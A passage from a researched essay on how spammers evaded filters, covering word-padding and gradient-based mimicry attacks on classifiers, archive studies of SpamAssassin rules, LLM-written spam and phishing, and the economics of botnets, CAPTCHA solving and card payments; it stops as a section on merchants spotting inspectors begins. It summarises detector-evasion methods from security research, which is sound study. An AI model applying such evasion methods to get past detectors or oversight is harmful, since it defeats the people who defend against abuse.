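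To test whether retraining would help, they padded spam with random words from a list of 1,000 until each message got past the filter or contained 100 added words. Against the original filters, this reduced the amount of spam blocked by 63% to 87% for naive Bayes and by more than 99% for maximum entropy. They then retrained each filter with 5,000 extra messages that included padded spam, giving those messages more weight than the old ones. The amount of padded spam the retrained filters blocked was within about 1.5% of the amount of unpadded spam the originals had blocked.

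That is a nearly complete recovery, but the spammers in the test did not search for new words afterwards. Lowd and Meek assume, and say they hope, that providers can retrain faster than spammers can search. They considered other defences but did not find them promising. A filter could look for lists of unrelated words, but a spammer can find and use real paragraphs that contain the words he wants. A filter could also give wrong answers at random to confuse the search, but the spammer can repeat each test and average the results.

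Sources disagree somewhat about how much this mattered outside the laboratory. Hayes's article in American Scientist cites a review by the programmer John Graham-Cumming, who concluded that innocent padding was likely to work only if the spammer could find out which messages had got through. Lowd and Meek's result with 112 guessed words suggests that feedback isn't strictly necessary, though it greatly reduces the number of words needed. Hayes also points out that when padded spam lands in the junk folder, retraining makes its innocent words slightly more suspicious to the filter. The filter may eventually junk real letters that use those words, an effect some spammers may have intended.

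### Mimicry as a term in an equation

Word lists suit filters that add up one weight per word. Many later detectors combine features in more complicated ways, so that the effect of one change depends on the others. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, showed how to attack any detector whose score changes smoothly as the input changes. The attacker starts with a malicious file *x*⁰ and looks for an altered version *x* that makes this quantity as small as possible:

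*g*(*x*) − (*λ*/*n*) Σ *k*((*x* − *xᵢ*)/*h*), where *x* differs from *x*⁰ by at most *d*max

The first term, *g*(*x*), is the detector's score, or the attacker's estimate of it. A positive score means malicious and a negative one means harmless. The limit *d*max keeps the attacker from making changes that take too much effort or stop the file from doing its job. The attacker's program uses *gradient descent*. It repeatedly makes the small change that would lower the total fastest, and stops when it can make no further progress.

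The second term makes the search favour mimicry. The *xᵢ* are *n* harmless files that the attacker has collected. The function *k* measures how similar the altered file is to each of them, from nearly 1 for a close match down towards 0, and *h* sets how quickly the similarity falls with distance. The sum is large when the altered file is close to many of the harmless files. Because the formula subtracts this sum, the search moves towards files that resemble the harmless ones, and *λ* sets how strongly.

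For example, suppose the attacker has two candidates. The first has a score of −0.5 but looks like nothing in his collection, so its average similarity is 0. The second has a score of −0.3 and an average similarity of 0.4. With *λ* = 0 he picks the first, because −0.5 is lower than −0.3. With *λ* = 1 the totals are −0.5 and −0.7, so he picks the second, accepting a worse score in exchange for looking more ordinary.

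He does this because he can't fully trust the score. A detector learns from examples, and its score is more or less arbitrary where it has seen few examples of any kind. The attacker's own estimate may also be wrong there. The real detector and his estimate are likely to agree near large numbers of harmless files. If he knew the detector exactly and could search every possible file, he could set *λ* to zero, and his file would not need to resemble harmless ones.

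Biggio and colleagues illustrate the difference with handwritten digits, where the aim was to make a detector classify a 3 as a 7. Without the mimicry term, the program produced an image that the detector classified as a 7 but barely resembled one. With the term, the score fell more slowly and the image came to look like a blend of the two digits.

They then attacked detectors that looked for malicious PDF files by counting about 100 keywords describing a file's structure. The attacker could only add keywords, because removing anything might break the file. A linear detector, which gives each keyword a fixed weight, almost always failed after 5 to 10 additions. Mimicry slowed this attack, which already worked without it. Neural networks seemed much tougher when the attack didn't use mimicry, because their scores were almost flat over large regions and the program often stopped for lack of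 a direction to follow. The mimicry term provided one, and the networks then failed far more often.

The attacker also didn't need to see inside the detector. In Biggio and colleagues' experiments, he could label 100 files by submitting them to the real detector, train a substitute on the answers, and attack the substitute. The results were only slightly worse than when he could see inside the real detector. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of attacks on PDF detectors, likewise reports that gradient attacks are less effective when the attacker has to build a substitute, but can still be very effective. The survey also covers genetic algorithms, which produce variants of a file and keep the best ones. This is literally selection, but it may take too many queries to be practical.

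Biggio and colleagues call a region a *blind spot* if few real files of any kind lie in it but the detector passes any file that does. They suggest designers penalise such regions, so that a file passes only if it closely resembles known harmless ones. An attacker would then have to imitate harmless files, which may be impossible for a file that must contain a working exploit. The stricter detector would probably also reject more harmless files.

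Which kind of disguise works depends partly on what the detector checks for. If it recognises only known bad signs, an attacker can get through by removing or diluting them, even if the result looks bizarre. If it passes only things that look familiar and harmless, the attacker has to imitate those. Many real spam filters were closer to the first kind, but programmers who expected filters to produce spam that reads like ordinary letters were assuming the second.

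### What the attacking program learns

Each of these attacks disguises a message or a file, so none of them is an example of software learning to deceive. A PDF with extra keywords contains the same keywords whoever inspects it. It does not check for a detector and cannot behave differently when there isn't one.

The program that makes the changes, Dalvi and colleagues' Adversary, is a better candidate. It comes close to passing Shkolnikov's test for a deceptive mechanism because its behaviour depends on the gain from misleading. It disguises the message if a delivered spam is worth 20 points, and stops if the gain falls below the smallest number of points it must give up for a disguise. But the researchers wrote that calculation into the program, so it did not arise from a contest with a filter, and disguise is useful to the program only in the task they gave it.

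Success does not change the evading program either. After Biggio and colleagues' attack evades one detector, it starts the same search again against the next. Only the substitute is trained, and it is a copy of the detector. These studies are good evidence that optimising against a detector quickly pushes inputs towards its blind spots, even with little knowledge of how the detector works. They are not evidence that the evading program acquires an aim or a general tendency to deceive. Such evidence would require at least training the evader itself over many contests and keeping the weights that did well.

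### Features that are expensive to fake

An evader can try again after a designer retrains the classifier or closes its blind spots. The designer can instead choose features that are hard to change. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with the finding that children from homes with many books do better at school. If a school admitted pupils on that basis, parents could buy books that nobody would read.

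In their model, a player called Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting, and a player called Contestant sees the rule and may alter his features before Jury applies it. Contestant gets 1 if Jury accepts him and −1 if not, so he alters his features only if doing so subtracts less than 2 from his payoff. Jury wants to classify him by his original features. The computer scientists Michael Brückner and Tobias Scheffer had earlier studied a version of this game for spam filters.

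Suppose the school wants children from homes with more than 50 books, and each book costs a family 0.05 units. A family will buy up to 39 books to get in, because 40 would cost the full 2 units. The school should therefore set its published limit at 90. A family with 51 books buys 39 more and gets in, while a family with 49 would need 41 and doesn't buy them. Every decision is correct, but the deserving family has had to buy 39 useless books. The scheme depends on the school knowing the price. If some families could get books at half price, a home with 12 books could reach the limit.

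By the same reasoning, when there are several features, Jury should weight each by how hard it is to fake, even if an easily faked feature predicts spam better in old data. Suppose that deleting a link is ten times as hard for a spammer as making his message longer. If the filter gives the two features equal weight, he will keep the link and add text. If it gives the link ten times the weight, changing his score by a point is equally hard either way. Graham had reached a similar view from experience, and in 2003 he advised filter writers to concentrate on links because these were the hardest part of a spam to change. Biologists' explanation of honest signals also relies on what cheaters would lose.

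Hardt and colleagues tried this on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian site for recommending places, half of which were spam. They assumed that links, phone numbers and follower counts were hard to change, and that word counts and capital letters were ten times easier. Their classifier did better than a standard one once spammers gamed the features even a little, including when these assumptions were somewhat wrong. But they simulated the gaming with a formula rather than observing actual spammers, and they admit that their estimates of difficulty were fairly arbitrary. The estimates would be wrong, for example, if a spammer found a cheap way to buy followers.

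The efficient method also requires that each state have a fixed value and that Contestant's cost of moving between two states be the difference in their values. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) objects that this makes moving between any two states free in at least one direction, which is often unrealistic. For example, if one spammer has an old account with few followers and another has a new account with many, each would incur a cost to get an account like the other's. For general costs, Hardt and colleagues proved that even approximating Jury's best rule closely is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless the widely held conjecture that P ≠ NP is false.

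Recent theory works within that limit. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) studies predictions that change the behaviour they predict, as a published spam rule does. It treats finding the best overall rule as infeasible in general and considers *local* optima instead, meaning rules that no small adjustment would improve. The result is about how hard it is to compute an ideal defence, not how well today's classifiers withstand an attacker who adapts. A filter can fall well short of the ideal and still make spam unprofitable if each new disguise costs the spammer more than it brings in.

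## Twelve years of spam measured against its filters

If the models are right, spammers should drop whatever a filter penalises, as long as they can do so with little effort or loss. Researchers can check this for email because volunteers have kept both the old spam and the old filters.

The filter in most of these studies is SpamAssassin, a free program that works mainly by rules. Each rule tests for one sign of spam, such as a subject line in capitals or any of four misspellings of "Viagra". Each match adds points to the message's score, and the program normally treats a message with more than five points as spam. Because each rule describes one trick, a researcher can run all the rules over an archive and measure how common each trick was each month.

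### Extinction and co-existence

Pu and Webb, of Georgia Tech, published a count of this kind in 2006 as *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques*. They borrowed two terms from biology, using *extinction* for techniques that fell to zero or nearly zero during the study and *co-existence* for those that lasted to the end although filters could detect them. They called the remaining trends complex, mostly because these fluctuated too much for either label.

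Irwin and Friedman (2008), in *Spam Construction Trends*, repeated the exercise on 169,274 spams dating from 2003 to 2007, taken from two South African mail systems: a personal server and one serving about 3,000 school users.

| Group | Pu and Webb | Irwin and Friedman |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 236 techniques (48%) | 316 techniques (51%) |
| Co-existence | 64 (13%) | 197 (31%) |
| Complex | 195 (39%) | 111 (18%) |

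Roughly half the techniques died out in both studies, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Pu and Webb had not published their method of sorting the curves, so Irwin and Friedman devised their own. Under their formula, a technique is extinct if no message used it in the last month, unless its curve fluctuated enough to be classed as complex. Their archive averaged 3,385 messages a month, so a technique used in one message in 3,000 would be missing from an average month about a third of the time by chance. Techniques that never appeared in the archive also counted as extinct, and most of the extinct techniques never reached a tenth of the mail.

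Both studies also used a single version of SpamAssassin for the whole period, so they could show that a technique declined, but not whether it declined before or after filters began checking for it.

### Six filters and two million spams

Calais Guerra and colleagues also examined how the filter changed over time. They used 2,223,353 messages from the Spam Archive, which Bruce Guenter has collected since 1998 with *spam traps*, addresses that exist only to attract spam. They ran every message up to early 2010 through six SpamAssassin releases, from 2002, 2003, 2004, 2005, 2007 and 2009. Because they could not recover all the old outside lists of known spam senders, they switched off the rules that consult those lists. The results therefore concern only what is in the message itself.

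An old release is useful here because its rules are fixed at what filter writers could recognise on a certain date. If spammers ignored filters and nothing else changed, the 2004 rules would match 2008 spam as often as 2004 spam. If spammers drop the tricks that filters detect, matches should become rarer after the release. An up-to-date filter would hide this decline, since its makers keep adding rules for new tricks. Biologists use the same method when they test phages against bacteria from earlier months.

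The first measure was how many of each release's new rules matched an average spam in each year. This number fell after the release date for every release except the last, from 2009, which had probably not been out long enough. It fell most slowly for the 2002 release, which included all the rules SpamAssassin's writers had accumulated up to then, so spammers evidently kept using some old tricks for years.

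Calais Guerra and colleagues also identified which release matched each message with the most rules. The 2007 release was the best for more than 65% of the spam sent in 2006, but for less than 30% of the spam sent in 2007. In 2010 the newest release was the best for about 60% of spam and older ones did better on the rest, so spam of several generations was circulating at once. They suggest that some senders were still using old bulk-mailing software or still believed the old tricks worked. The 2007 release began to do better again in 2010, perhaps because spammers had noticed that its successor was worse at catching one of their earlier tactics.

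Most individual techniques became rarer after a release began to detect them, though some became much more common.

| Sign in the message | Share of spam before detection | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid message ID in the style of Microsoft Outlook | 23% | 1% |
| Invalid date | 23% | 4% |
| Sender's address ends in numbers | 19% | 6% |
| Subject line all in capitals | 13% | 1% |
| Instructions for removal from the list | 11% | 0% |
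| Sending computer's name contains its numeric address | 2% | 9% |
| Drug name in the sender's name | 1% | 8% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 1% | 5% |

Finally, they recorded which of the six releases would have caught each message and used a program to group messages with similar records. This produced four groups. The columns on the right show the share of each group that each release caught.

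| Share of archive | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41% | 57% | 79% | 83% | 88% | 98% | 97% |
| 36% | 7% | 6% | 2% | 22% | 100% | 99% |
| 12% | 18% | 20% | 1% | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| 11% | 17% | 15% | 2% | 2% | 33% | 0% |

The largest group of spam was mostly easy to catch. Even the 2002 release caught more than half of it, and the two newest caught nearly all. Calais Guerra and colleagues call it "classical" spam and suspect it names Viagra and pills without disguise. It still made up about a fifth of spam at the end of the period.

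The second group became prevalent around 2004 and got past the first four releases. The 2007 release caught virtually all of it, yet spammers kept sending it, and it made up almost half of all spam at the end. The third group stayed below a tenth of spam until 2007, then grew until the 2009 release recognised it.

The remaining 11% defeated every release, and most of it is old spam, from before 2002. Filters older than the six in the study had probably caught it, and later filter writers had dropped the rules once it became rare. If spammers had steadily improved their disguises, the spam that defeated every release would be mostly recent. When the groups are weighted by size, the 2002 release would have caught about 30% of the whole archive and the 2009 release about 87%, although the later filter writers had the advantage of having seen most of the spam.

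### Whether filters caused the decline

Calais Guerra and colleagues take the falling numbers as a sign that spammers notice detection and react. But the numbers could also fall without any reaction, because of when developers write rules. Suppose ten tricks each spread to 20% of spam and fade within two years, for reasons unrelated to filters. If developers write a rule for each trick near its peak, all ten will decline after their rules appear.

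Several details fit this explanation. Every release except the study's first, in 2002, did best on spam from the year before it came out. New rules tended to appear once a kind of spam exceeded 10% of the total. The ten techniques with the largest falls all started at 11% or more, and the ten with the largest rises all started at 3% or less. This is partly arithmetic, since a technique at 3% can't fall by ten points.

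Tricks that hide words inside a message's HTML code, the formatting language of web pages, began to decline at the end of 2003. The filter rules that detect them first appeared in the 2004 release, so spammers can't have been reacting to that release, though they may have been reacting to some other filter. This timing is a problem for the claim that filters caused the decline, which Pu and Webb had made and which Calais Guerra and colleagues say the release history supports.

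The archive also changed. *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years* (Wang, Irani and Pu, 2013), which used the same collection, reports Guenter's explanation for a surge in 2006. One trap with a wild-card address attracted more and more spam, mostly duplicates, so he disabled it after that year. If Calais Guerra and colleagues' copy of the archive included this trap, its closure could explain part of the sudden drop in the share of spam that the 2007 release matched best.

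*The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (jmason.ie, 2005), by SpamAssassin developer Justin Mason, provides a more direct test. It follows one rule about the format of the markers that separate the parts of a message. The rule matched 17% of the project's spam and no wanted mail. It entered the project's public code in May 2004, where any spammer could have read it, and reached ordinary users in September. During those four months, it kept catching about as much spam as before. It caught gradually less after the release, but was still catching a good portion in May 2005.

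Mason had picked the rule to show that successful rules can last, so it isn't typical. He suspected that many spammers used pirated mailing programs and couldn't get updates, and that they cared less about SpamAssassin than about AOL's filter, which protected far more potential customers. Spammers responded faster elsewhere, for example at Hotmail, where they gave up numeric codes for letters. SpamAssassin's rules may therefore be more useful as a record of spammers' tricks than as an explanation for their decline. Testing whether spammers dropped techniques because of the rules or because fashions changed would require comparing techniques that received a rule with equally common ones that did not, and Calais Guerra and colleagues' design doesn't include that comparison.

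Another limitation of spam traps is that they record what people send, not what reaches an inbox. A crude message in the archive may have fooled no filter. Its sender may not have known, or may have made a profit by reaching enough people without a good filter. The spam that ordinary users saw was presumably better disguised than the average spam in the archive. The traps will also tend to miss messages written for a particular person, because nobody uses the trap addresses.

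### How fast spam changes

Terry Sullivan argued in 2004 that the constant change in spam was largely a myth. According to Calais Guerra and colleagues, he applied SpamAssassin's rules to 2,500 spam messages and used principal component analysis, which compresses many overlapping measurements into a few summary dimensions. Two dimensions preserved 86% of the information, with 70% in one that did not vary over time and 16% in one that did.

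Thomas Juntunen (2004), who supplied Sullivan with about 12,000 messages he had saved since late 2000, summed up the finding on the SpamBayes developers' mailing list by saying that spam changes much more slowly than people think. He added in a later post that, as far as he understood, Sullivan had not analysed the text of the messages. That leaves a large gap, because rules written by 2003 can't detect a trick that nobody had yet thought of, and they may give two sales pitches the same result even if the wording is entirely different. Sullivan showed that the known signs of spam kept occurring together in similar ways for about three years.

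John Graham-Cumming, who kept a public catalogue of spammers' tricks, had the opposite impression. The abstract of his 2007 talk, Virus Bulletin's *The Spammers' Compendium*, describes spammers as "still constantly innovating". Both men could be right, because a catalogue gains an entry whenever somebody invents a trick, even if hardly anyone uses it.

A later study of the Spam Archive also found considerable stability. Bhuthegowda (2018), in *Methods for Analyzing the Evolution of Email Spam*, trained a separate classifier on the spam of each year from 2000 to 2016 and tested it on the other years. The classifier for 2000 was much less accurate on spam sent after 2001, perhaps because it had few examples to learn from. The classifiers for 2005, 2010 and 2015 stayed accurate across the whole period. The words "free", "money" and "Viagra" were among the strongest signs of spam in 2000 and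 2001, but were later replaced by foreign character encodings and Russian web addresses.

The stability is probably exaggerated, though. Bhuthegowda used the same wanted mail every year, written by employees of the energy company Enron in about 2000 and 2001. Two of the strongest signs of wanted mail were the names "dave" and "daren". A classifier can do well on such data by recognising Enron's office mail, even if the spam changes. Bhuthegowda also notes that the rise of character encodings could come from the age of the Enron messages.

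Wang and colleagues, by contrast, stress how much changed. They examined 5.1 million messages from 1998 to mid-2013. The share of spam with HTML pages peaked in 2003, 2007 and 2009, and the share with links peaked in 2004, 2008 and 2012. Spammers also stopped copying messages to long lists of recipients, possibly because filters had started to count recipients. The average number of computers that a message passed through rose from two to almost eight. They conclude that spammers were becoming more sophisticated and harder to trace.

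The number of relays is hard to interpret without figures for legitimate mail, which may also have passed through more machines as mail systems grew. Senders can also forge part of the relay record, though Wang and colleagues think few do. Their analysis of topics is even less reliable. They took "dass", a frequent word in June 2008, to be the name of a fighter aircraft's defence system. It was more probably the German word for "that", since "euro", "kinder" and "angst" were frequent in the same month. Some of the apparent changes of topic may therefore reflect only the language the spam was written in.

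They did find clearer examples of mimicry. Many messages gave a sender's address at the recipient's own domain, and by 2013 the most common topic was account information, which included false notices from social networks asking people to confirm a registration or reset a password. Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus company, reported in its review of 2006 that spammers were disguising advertisements as personal letters so that people would read to the end. Such imitation may help a message get past a filter, but it has to work on the reader whether or not there is a filter.

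### Spam written by language models

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, spammers gained easy access to the AI that Graham had thought they would need to rewrite their pitches. *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) measured how much spammers had used it. The team came from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the email security company Barracuda.

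Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) summarises the results from February 2022 to April 2025. By April 2025, language models were writing 51% of the spam. The share was only 14% for *business email compromise*, in which a fraudster asks someone such as a finance director to transfer money.

Nobody labels spam with its true author, so the researchers needed a way to find out how often their detectors were wrong. They assumed that people had written practically all the mail sent before ChatGPT. Any message from that time that a detector attributes to AI is then a false alarm. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 2% of human writing and catches 90% of machine writing. If it flags 40% of a later month's spam, the true share *s* satisfies

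0.40 = 0.90*s* + 0.02(1 − *s*)

and is about 43%. The true share is higher than the flagged share because the detector misses more machine-written messages than it wrongly flags human ones. Hao and colleagues took their published figures from their most precise detector and regard them as conservative.

The estimate could still be too high if human writing has changed since 2022. For example, a spammer who runs his own text through a grammar checker may now sound more like a language model, and testing on old mail would not reveal the extra false alarms. The figure also counts messages, not senders, so a few very large campaigns could make up much of the total.

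The machine-written messages were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors. Some were reworded versions of one another, which Barracuda interprets as spammers testing which wording gets past defences and attracts more clicks, as marketers do with advertisements. That is plausible, but having several versions does not show that anyone compared their results. In Columbia Engineering's announcement, Hao says that attackers mainly use AI to improve their writing, not to change strategy, and that this makes spam harder to detect.

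The two motives are hard to separate because correct English removes signs that filters use and also makes a message more credible. But the machine-written messages were about as urgent as the human ones, which favours persuasion as the motive. A spammer who cared mostly about filters would have reason to tone down phrases like "click this button now", which are a familiar sign of spam.

The study's data consisted of malicious mail that Barracuda had detected, so it could not measure whether AI helps spam evade filters. If AI-written messages got through more often, they would be underrepresented in the data, and the true share of AI-written spam would be higher than 51%.

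Language models have made some phishing more persuasive. Phishing is mail that tries to trick people into, for example, revealing a password. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, from 2026, describes an experiment with 7,700 participants. The researchers searched the web for information about each participant and had a language model automatically write a message based on it. People clicked almost three times as often as they did on generic phishing. Generic phishing worked equally well whether a person or a model wrote it, so the advantage came from the personal details and not from better prose. Spammers would have good reason to adopt such a tool for the extra clicks even if no filter existed.

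### What became better disguised

The best evidence of selection comes from spam templates. Spammers repeatedly changed wording and formatting, and many tricks for concealing text disappeared after a few years. But concealment did not increase steadily, since undisguised "classical" spam survived throughout and the 2009 rules could recognise most of the archive. Mimicry of wanted mail probably increased more, first with false account notices and then with fluent machine-written English. Nobody has measured by how much, because that would require wanted mail from the same years, which spam traps don't collect.

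Some of the changes must have involved the mailing programs. A message's ID is normally created by the program rather than by whoever writes the text, so the invalid Outlook IDs were failed imitations of Outlook. When they fell from 23% to 1% of spam, either programmers had corrected the imitation, which would make the program itself a better mimic, or customers had moved to other software. But a program that forges an ID correctly does so for every recipient, and nothing in these archives suggests that it behaved differently when it detected signs of a test.

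The businesses probably changed as well. Removal instructions may have vanished because spammers deleted them, or because the senders who bothered to include them gave up, as Graham had predicted. Of the ten signs that grew most after detection, five concern the name that a sending computer gives when it connects to a mail server. These names often reveal an ordinary home computer, and by then spammers were sending much of their mail through infected ones. This method was more successful because it helped them get around blocks on known senders, even though it made the mail easier for content filters to recognise.

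The AI-written share of spam rose from practically nothing to half in under two and a half years, faster than anything in the SpamAssassin record. The rise came from outside the contest between spammers and filters, because spammers adopted language models that companies had trained for other customers. Filters may have influenced which of the resulting messages spammers sent again, but there is no sign in the data that the filters influenced any model's weights.

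## What the spam business rewarded

Spam archives show what spammers sent, but not which campaigns made money and were worth repeating. A campaign is profitable if

share of messages that lead to a sale × profit per sale > cost of sending one message

Better disguise raises the left side by getting more messages past filters. A spammer can also find a product with a bigger margin or a cheaper way to send, and neither requires disguise.

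### Twenty-eight sales

Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, measured this by infiltrating Storm, a *botnet*, or network of infected computers that criminals control remotely. A few master servers issued the work, infected computers called "workers" sent the mail, and other infected computers called "proxies" passed orders down and reports back up. Any newly infected machine that outsiders could reach over the internet could become a proxy, so the researchers infected eight machines of their own. Over the experiment, 75,869 workers connected to them.

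Each worker received a message template, a list of addresses and word lists for filling in the template, so that every message was different. As these instructions passed through, the researchers replaced the links with links to their own copies of the advertised websites. One copied an online pharmacy that mainly sold "male-enhancement" drugs. It worked normally until the customer pressed "Checkout" and got an error page. The researchers counted each attempted checkout as a sale, although they could not tell whether the customer would have paid.

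| Stage of the pharmacy campaign | Number | Share of addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses targeted | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Messages that a mail server accepted | about 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempts to buy | 28 | 0.000008% |

That is one sale per 12.4 million messages. The 28 orders were worth $2,731.88, or about $98 each. If the spammer keeps half as his commission, he earns

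(28 ÷ 347.6 million) × $98 × 0.5 = $0.0000039 per message

or about $4 per million. The going price for sending a million spams was a little under $80. A spammer who hired Storm at that price would have lost nearly all his money.

Yet Storm kept sending pharmacy spam, and Kanich and colleagues suspect that its operators ran the campaign themselves. It targeted almost the same distribution of addresses as the campaigns that spread Storm's own software, and only the operators had reason to run those campaigns. If they did run the pharmacy campaign, sending the spam cost them little beyond the wages of perhaps two or three good programmers. Scaling up from the roughly 1.5% of the botnet's traffic they had handled, the researchers estimated sales for the whole campaign at about $3.5 million a year. They warn that this estimate rests on one campaign and very few sales.

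If better disguise had got every message past the mail servers, and the extra recipients had responded like the others, earnings would have risen to about $16 per million, still far below $80. Cheap sending therefore mattered more than getting past the mail server.

After a mail provider accepts a message, another filter sorts it into the inbox or the junk folder. In the researchers' test accounts, Gmail put about 7 in every 100,000 pharmacy messages in the inbox, Yahoo about 2, and Hotmail none. A disguise that reliably got messages past these filters could have been very profitable, but Storm didn't have one, even though it varied every message.

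Storm's customers probably came mostly from places with weaker filters. Many smaller mail systems appeared to have no effective protection. Response rates were highest in India, Pakistan and Bulgaria and lowest in the United States. Kanich and colleagues mostly attribute such differences to the quality of filtering and to what users knew about spam. Storm could therefore make money without defeating the best defences.

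Storm's software did react to signs of inspection. In ;login:'s *Interview with Stefan Savage* (2011), Savage, one of the researchers, recalls that its operators had added code that profiled visitors, and that a flood of traffic hit his team's machine as a result. But the operators wrote this behaviour deliberately, and the software attacked the inspector instead of appearing harmless.

### Buying a way past the defence

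The economists Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, describe the contest as a sequence of defences and replies.

| Defence | Spammers' reply | What the reply required |
|---|---|---|
| Filters that read the message | Misspellings, and text inside images | New templates and mailing software |
| Blacklists of computers that send spam | Botnets | A large supply of infected computers |
| CAPTCHAs | Human solvers, at about $1 per thousand by 2009 | Cheap labour |
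| Users' votes on what is spam | 1.1 million sleeper accounts that voted "not spam" | Accounts in bulk |

Only the first of these replies changed the message. Blacklists worked quickly against individual machines. Kanich and colleagues checked 40,864 of Storm's worker machines against one widely used blacklist and found that 81% appeared on it at some point. Most of these were listed before the researchers saw them receive any instructions, and half of the rest were listed within an hour and a half. Storm's operators did not need to make any one machine look legitimate, because they could keep infecting new ones.

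A CAPTCHA is a puzzle, such as a row of distorted letters, that a website uses to keep programs out. Spammers needed to solve CAPTCHAs to open email accounts in bulk. Some firms sold automatic solvers, but spammers could also pay for human solvers, so their demand did not necessarily select for software that was better at imitating people. Krebs on Security (2010) describes a service called Captchabot that passed the puzzles to workers in China, India and Eastern Europe, who earned pennies per hour. It charged $1 for about 1,000 solutions, claimed a success rate of at least 80%, and billed only for correct answers.

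Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010) studied these services in *Re: CAPTCHAs* and argued that CAPTCHAs had become more an economic obstacle than a technical one. They write that the solving industry "bypasses the underlying technological issue completely", according to the conclusion reproduced in the blog post *Economics of CAPTCHA* (2010). They still think CAPTCHAs are useful, because even a small charge makes some abuse unprofitable and so leaves less for more expensive defences to handle.

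The voting scheme was more devious. Because providers' filters learned from users' votes, spammers sent their messages to accounts they controlled as well as to real people, and used those accounts to vote that the messages were legitimate. At $1 per thousand, solving one CAPTCHA for each of the 1.1 million accounts would have cost only $1,100. The scheme was plainly deceptive, and the accounts imitated ordinary users, but the software only had to press a button to vote.

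Rao and Reiley selected well-known moves for their sequence, so three out of four is not a measured rate. Botnets were also complex. Storm had an encrypted network for finding other infected machines and its own language for writing spam templates, and Kanich and colleagues think that content filters forced spammers to develop such software. Still, much of the programming went into controlling many machines at once, and spammers who lacked the skill to do this could rent a botnet.

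There was also little money for anything cleverer. Rao and Reiley estimate that spam costs American firms and consumers about $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertise take in about $200 million worldwide. The revenue figure is rough. *Show Me the Money*, by Kanich, Weaver and colleagues, is one of the studies behind such estimates, and it calls existing knowledge of the business "poor at best". But even if the whole trade had spent a tenth of that revenue on better disguises, that would have been about $20 million a year.

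If spammers pay to get past detectors, defenders can try to raise the price. Google (2015) reports that it examined everything a criminal needs to register accounts in bulk and raised the black-market price of Google accounts by 30–40%. The most important example concerns something spammers need after a message has worked.

### The banks behind the spam

By 2010, few spammers ran their own shops. Most worked on commission for an *affiliate programme*, a business that designed the shop's website, took the payments and arranged for a supplier to ship the goods. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) tried to find which part of this arrangement would be hardest to replace in *Click Trajectories*. They collected nearly a billion web addresses, mostly from spam, between August and October 2010, and sorted the sites by affiliate programme. Then they bought herbal products, over-the-counter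 drugs, imitation watches and software from the sites. They paid with cards from a cooperating company, which could tell them which bank had received each payment.

In a card payment, the bank that issued the customer's card sends the money through a network such as Visa to the merchant's bank, called the *acquiring bank*. The 76 purchases with payment records went through only 13 acquiring banks. Three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the goods advertised, weighted by the amount of spam. This assumes that all the sites in a programme used the same bank, which was true of nearly all the sites the researchers bought from.

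| Resource | Largest supplier's share | How easily a merchant could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Domain names | Almost 40% | Under $1 each in bulk |
| Web servers | Just over 10% | From about $30 a month, or on infected computers |
| Card payments | Over 60% | Days or weeks, with setup fees |

Banks were a better target than domain registrars because they were harder for spammers to replace. Domain registration was also concentrated, with one company registering almost 40% of the names, but there were about 900 accredited registrars, and spammers had shown that they could switch quickly. Few banks would knowingly accept such merchants. Levchenko and colleagues kept buying for another four months and found that many programmes had changed banks, but only one bank was new to the study.

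Imitating a letter from a friend may get a spam message past a filter, but the merchant still needs a bank account to collect the customer's money. Levchenko and colleagues suggested that American banks refuse certain payments to the acquiring banks that served spam merchants.

### What happened when Visa acted

In June 2011 Visa tightened its rules on online pharmacies and counterfeit goods. Brand owners also began making test purchases and complaining to the card networks, which could identify the acquiring bank and threaten it with fines. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) tracked the results by placing 676 orders over two years with 25 drug programmes and 15 that sold counterfeit software. Of those orders, 429 went through.

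The researchers looked at what happened after a merchant stopped using an account, and compared accounts that had drawn a complaint with those that had not.

| Next order from the same programme | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No later order succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints clearly forced merchants to change banks. The last row is much weaker evidence that complaints put them out of business. For software, the failure rate was 38% after a complaint and 18% otherwise, but the 38% is 6 accounts out of 16. For drugs, the rate was lower after a complaint.

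Changing banks was expensive. Banks typically held back 10% of a risky merchant's revenue for three to six months to cover refunds and fines, and a merchant who lost his account could lose that money, sometimes more than $1 million. The test purchase that started the process of losing the account cost the defender a few tens of dollars. This reverses the usual position in spam, where the defender pays far more than the attacker.

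The merchants provide better evidence of closures. In late November 2011, after a large software company began complaining about every programme that sold its products, one programme told its affiliates that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that all the counterfeit-software programmes had closed. At least two survived, but the researchers also found counterfeit software much harder to buy. The campaign against drug sellers was less thorough and more of them carried on, though one affiliate complained in March 2012 that "Visa is burning us with napalm".

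McCoy and colleagues showed that payment pressure damaged businesses that had survived years of filtering, but they did not measure whether people received less spam. Park (2016), in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, found that payment pressure also limited services that sell attacks on websites.

### Merchants learn to spot inspectors

Pressure on payments created a second contest, in which test buyers and card networks were the detectors, so there was still some reward for evasion.

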